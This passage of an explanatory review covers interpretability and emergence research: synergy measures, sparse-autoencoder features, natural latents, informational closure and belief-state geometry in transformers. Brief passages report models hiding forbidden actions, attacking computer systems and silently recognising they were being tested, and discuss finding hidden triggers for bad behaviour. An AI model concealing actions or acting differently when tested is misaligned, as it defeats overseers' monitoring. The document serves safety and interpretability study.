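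Swapping avoids two of the difficulties with EI. It copies states from real runs, so researchers don't have to decide whether to treat all possible states as equally likely. It also doesn't average over the detailed states that make up a large-scale state. If two patterns of activity are both supposed to mean 9 but lead to different answers, the swaps will fail and reveal the error.

Researchers can calculate an emergence measure from statistics on chosen parts of a network without knowing what the network is doing, and the result is a score or a map. Interpretability researchers usually start from a behaviour or a set of activations and end with named features, a circuit or a tested high-level model. In their causal tests, they change particular content and predict a particular result. Calculating Ψ from ordinary activity involves no causal test, and switching off heads in the core study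 shows that a component matters, but not what it does.

Emergence measures can require few resources, though. The core study recorded only about 6,000 tokens per model. A sparse autoencoder typically trains on many millions of tokens, and a person or another model must then interpret thousands of features. A traced circuit may explain only a single behaviour on a few prompts.

Measuring synergy takes less effort than analyzing circuits, and could guide that analysis. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest computing synergy at individual tokens to find the moments when an output depends on several heads together, and looking for circuits there. Riedl and Rosas point to a case that could test this. Researchers using causal abstraction found that language models normally store different characters' beliefs separately, and use particular heads to combine them when one character's belief depends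 on another's. If synergy scores are useful for finding circuits, they should identify those heads without researchers specifying them in advance.

### Whether single features are the right unit

Autoencoder features may not be the natural parts of a network either. Matthew Clarke, a PIBBSS fellow who presented at the same 2024 symposium as Spychala, reports in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that features are active together in clusters, and that a cluster can cover a meaningful range of variation that no single feature does. Some clusters combine simpler meanings, and others help resolve an ambiguous word.

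Co-occurrence doesn't establish synergy, because two features that are always active together may be redundant. To find synergy, someone would have to show that the pair predicts the model's next token better than the two features' separate information can explain. Clarke also found that most features made sense individually, and that clusters became smaller and rarer in autoencoders with more features. The clusters may therefore result more from the autoencoder being too small than from anything about the network.

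Making the autoencoder larger doesn't lead to final units, however. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders and found that many split further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The results also depend on the autoencoder's design. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that common types of autoencoder assume different geometries and do well only on concepts that fit those geometries.

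Nick Cammarata of Goodfire goes further in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in that early image model. Cammarata found that in models with better architectures but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If that holds generally, researchers could go back to treating neurons as the parts of a network.

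### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Leading teams have meanwhile become less interested in a complete account of how networks work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can check on concrete tasks. One reason was an Anthropic study in which adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

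Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a weaker safeguard. Several have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to learn why. Lindsey adds that the team is studying model cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which is close to what Spychala set out to do, though Anthropic's tools are very different.

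One of these tools describes activations in words. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team confirmed its findings by other methods.

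Such a description is also a kind of coarse-graining, since many different activations could produce the same sentence. Training selects it for how well it recovers the present activation, whereas a macro-variable must predict its own future to score well on Ψ. An evaluator can read the description immediately, which is a considerable advantage over a score.

The two approaches may also connect directly. Anthropic reports an emergent "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from the output, and neuroscientists associate a global workspace with the brain regions that inspired the term "synergistic core". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, with versions for open models. A researcher could use it to check whether the heads with the highest synergy scores contribute most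 to those concepts.

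## Natural abstractions and other PIBBSS work on levels of description

In most cases, someone has to propose a macro-variable before they can score it with an emergence measure. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who publishes on LessWrong, has a theory about which macro-variables are worth proposing and why people and machines might settle on the same ones.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, as a traffic report is simpler than the traffic. Wentworth claims that these simple summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. A wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones, he argues, because little else about a system matters at a distance, whatever the design of the mind observing it. If the hypothesis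 is true, an AI system will have internal counterparts of many human concepts, which Wentworth expects to make alignment much simpler.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and you don't know which. You toss it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias is very nearly a natural latent over the two batches, because it meets two conditions:

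- **Mediation:** the parts are independent of each other once you know the latent. If you know the bias, the first batch gives you no further help in predicting the second.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine the latent. Either batch alone tells you, almost with certainty, which bias the coin has.

A single toss gives only about 0.53 bits of information about the bias, so redundancy fails if each toss counts as a part. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two batches. A looser version of the condition requires only that you can work out the latent when any one part is missing, which is easy with 999 tosses out of 1,000. Temperature is similar, in that separate regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature but are otherwise unrelated in their details.

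In the main theorem, two people, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. If each observation alone determines Alice's latent, then Alice's latent is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it too. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

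The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias asks whether a batch of 1,000 tosses has mostly heads. Seeing a second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. By the theorem, knowing the true bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

This result is useful but weaker than the hypothesis. Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into observations, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also shows only that someone could compute Alice's concept from Bob's, which may be difficult in practice. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for why different minds would converge. A system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that connects its observations, and a natural latent is the smallest such variable.

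### Objections to the hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematics of redundant information describes those abstractions. The reviewers wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, but criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They doubted that more theory was a good way to find out whether different systems learn similar abstractions.

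Wentworth largely agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support. In particular, he had assumed from experience with physics that when two parts of the world share some value exactly, the shared value will be simple. But it can be complex. For example, the natural latent of two copies of a long novel is the novel's entire text.

The 2025 theorems improve the theory, but Wentworth and Lorell present no experiment on a trained network. They instead cite other people's findings, such as the success of merging separately trained networks, as evidence that modern networks converge on common representations.

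A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* suggests that abstractions might be useful without being unique, just as competing schools of science can each have a workable theory of the same thing. This matters for safety because an AI system's concepts could then be useful and still differ from ours. The commenter remained hopeful that an AI system could produce a manageable list of useful abstractions that includes the human ones.

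*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis more directly, and acknowledges that it overlaps with an earlier argument that abstractions depend on the observer. Critics have also asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems with different abstractions do not. One possible test would be to train several networks in an artificial world with a known natural latent and check whether they all represent it in an easily readable form.

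### Redundancy and synergy

Natural latents and Ψ favour almost opposite kinds of variable. Spychala, Wentworth and Rosas do not make this comparison, but two small systems are enough to show the difference.

The first is the two-bit system that preserves only its parity, for which Ψ is 1 bit. Parity is not a natural latent over the two bits. It fails the redundancy condition because you can't determine it from either bit alone. It also fails the mediation condition, because once you know the parity, you can determine either bit from the other.

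Now suppose a single random bit never changes and is stored in two places. The bit is an exact natural latent, since you can read it from either place and nothing else connects the two. But Ψ subtracts the bit once for each copy, giving 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and correcting for the double counting raises Ψ only to 0.

A network could contain both kinds of variable. If a dozen attention heads each recorded that the model was being tested, Ψ for that variable would be strongly negative, although an evaluator would very much want to find it. A search for natural latents over individual heads should find it easily. But the same search would miss a trigger for bad behaviour that depended on whether two internal signals matched, if neither signal alone carried any information about whether they did.

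The contrast depends on comparing different parts of the system at one moment. Wentworth and Lorell also compare a system's states at two moments, and expect a conserved quantity to be a natural latent between them if everything else gets scrambled. Parity fits this description exactly, because you can compute it from the whole state at either moment, and the two states are independent once you know it. So parity is a natural latent across time but not across the two bits, and anyone searching a network for natural latents should probably try both divisions.

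Redundancy is a problem for Ψ in practice. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied a network with 500 fixed, randomly connected units and a small trained layer that summarised their activity to predict a chaotic system. Ψ for the summary was negative throughout training, even after a partial correction for double counting, so they interpreted only its changes. Ψ fell for about 10 passes through the data and then rose, with half of the rise complete by about the fortieth pass.

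They also tested for something closer to Wentworth's convergence. They trained networks with 100 different settings of the fixed part and measured how far the summary still depended on those settings:

Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the summary) / (information about the settings in the units)

Λ rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of that rise complete after about 8 passes, well before Ψ recovered. The summaries therefore became less dependent on the particular network before they became better at predicting themselves. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the prediction targets, Λ still reached about 0.85, but Ψ did not recover.

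This is only modest support for natural abstractions, because the settings varied by no more than 30% around one good design. Rajpal and Goodman also described each summary only by how much information it carried about the true state of the chaotic system, so two summaries could match on that measure and still contain different information.

### Self-contained levels

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists natural latents alongside factored space models and a 2025 talk by Fernando Rosas on identifying abstractions. It estimates that the area has one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers. Several of these researchers have links to PIBBSS. In the paper by Sas and colleagues, Rosas, who works at Sussex and helped develop Ψ, acknowledged support from a PIBBSS affiliateship.

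In *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a good macro-level is one that runs by its own rules, as software does. A program that adds two numbers gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. The central condition is informational closure, which holds when the microscopic details don't improve predictions of the macro-variable's future. For a macro-variable Z computed from a detailed system X, it requires:

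I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

One example from Rosas and colleagues is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. The chance that the left chamber loses a molecule depends on how many it contains, but not on which ones, so the number of molecules on the left is informationally closed. They prove that closure also gives full control if the researcher has measured the whole system. Setting the number on the left then influences that number's future as much as placing every molecule would.

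They also apply the idea to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which neurons switch on and off until they settle into a stored pattern. The network's current activity affects each neuron's input only through its similarity to each stored pattern. So if a thousand neurons store five patterns, the five similarity scores are enough to predict how those scores will change. This is an attractive example of a macro-level in a neural network, but a formula sets the network's connections, and the paper doesn't test the idea on a network that learned from data.

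Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed a very similar criterion, called dynamical independence, in 2021, and Rosas and colleagues present their framework as an extension of it. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) contains an earlier version of the idea. It suggests measuring how much the details improve predictions of a macro-variable, then searching for the macro-variable with the smallest improvement. Such a search could give an evaluator candidate macro-variables without anyone having to guess them.

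Closure is too easy to satisfy. Both the parity and the copied bit are informationally closed, although Ψ gives them opposite signs. A fresh coin toss at every step is also closed, because no detail of the past helps to predict it. To deal with coin tosses, Rosas and colleagues also ask what computation a level performs. They group all pasts that lead to the same predictions, and treat a level as trivial if there is only one group, as with coin tosses. A lasting random bit has two groups, so it is not trivial.

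They concede that these groups are hard to estimate from data on large systems. The survey *Emergence* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about how the closures relate to novelty, which many people take to be the point of emergence. A closed grouping can also leave out what matters for safety. In the earlier four-state example, the grouping that hides the system's false report is informationally closed.

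### Belief states in transformers

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers work on computational mechanics, the theory of prediction from which Rosas took the idea of grouping pasts. In this theory, a good high-level description of the past is the simplest one that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. Of the three PIBBSS-linked lines of work, theirs has produced the most experiments on trained networks.

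For example, suppose a source endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a fresh coin toss. You start reading at a random point and see a 0. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a toss that happened to come up 0. There is therefore a 2/3 chance that the fixed 1 comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. These probabilities over the source's hidden positions are a belief state, and each new symbol updates them by Bayes' rule:

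new belief in j = Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(symbol, then j | i) / P(symbol)

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer keeps such beliefs. Shai and one co-author listed PIBBSS as an affiliation. The team trained a small model to predict a source with three hidden states. Each belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this source the possible beliefs form a fractal. A transformer's layers successively add to a list of numbers called the residual stream. A linear map from this stream's 64 dimensions to a plane reproduced the fractal. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the map was not simply imposing the expected shape.

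A second source produced two random bits and then a third that showed whether they differed. Here, different beliefs often gave the same odds for the next symbol, but the transformer still represented them differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than those between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so a search for a macro-variable one layer at a time would have missed it.

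These experiments used sources with three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model used the beliefs. They also pointed out that a full set of beliefs for ordinary language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, including Rosas, 2026) found that a network can save dimensions by representing independent sources separately. The researchers combined five such sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and gave the model one token for each combination of outputs. Tracking the sources jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity. It had learned to represent the sources separately, although nothing in the tokens marked them.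 When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, models still began by tracking the sources separately and only later expanded into more dimensions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to interacting agents.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in large models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, they gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources. They could read the correct belief state from the models' activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the belief with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

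This is causal evidence about the content of a macro-variable, which the synergistic core study lacks. However, a belief state includes the information needed to predict the next token, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that this information alone might explain the changed predictions. They also chose sources with low randomness and distinctive geometry, and some results were weaker in the smallest model.

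Belief geometries are much harder to find with ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a search through groups of autoencoder features found only one group supported by both prediction and intervention tests. Features can form the expected shape by covering different ranges of one variable, without representing uncertainty. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory describes the ideal predictor but does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences absent from its training data.

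Computational mechanics is still the most specific guide to choosing a macro-variable, because researchers can use it to predict what the variable should look like before they examine the network's internals. They can do this only if they know the hidden process that generates the data, and nobody knows that process for ordinary text or for the situations in which a model might deceive its operators.

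### Macro-variables in causal models

Even a well-chosen macro-variable is awkward to describe as a cause. Researchers usually represent causes with graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and missing arrows indicate independence. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), whose co-author Magdalena Wache gave PIBBSS as an affiliation, shows why these graphs fail for macro-variables.

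Suppose that Y is the average speed of the cars on a road, and that a noisy roadside sensor displays Z, which depends only on Y. If you know the average, knowing the individual speeds doesn't help you predict the display any better. The reverse is also true, because you can calculate the average from the individual speeds. No causal graph can represent both facts while also showing that the display depends on the traffic. The causal abstraction method used in interpretability avoids this problem by keeping separate models for the two levels and translating between them.

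Garrabrant and colleagues put both levels into one model. They describe every possible state of the world as a combination of values, one for each independent factor. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors needed to determine it. Two variables whose histories share no factor are independent, whatever the probabilities of each factor's values.

Two coin tosses show why this is useful. If both coins are fair, the first toss gives no information about whether the two will match. But the history of "they match" includes both tosses, so it overlaps with the history of the first. The independence holds only because the odds are fair, and it disappears if the second coin lands heads 60% of the time. Similarly, when a researcher looks for synergy in a network, a unit can seem irrelevant to a macro-variable under one set of inputs and informative under another.

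The framework treats every function of the factors alike, so it does not rank macro-variables. It could help someone state precisely what a candidate macro-variable depends on, but Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability only as an interest and report no experiment on a trained model. Such an experiment would require choosing the factors first, and many different sets of factors can fit the same data.
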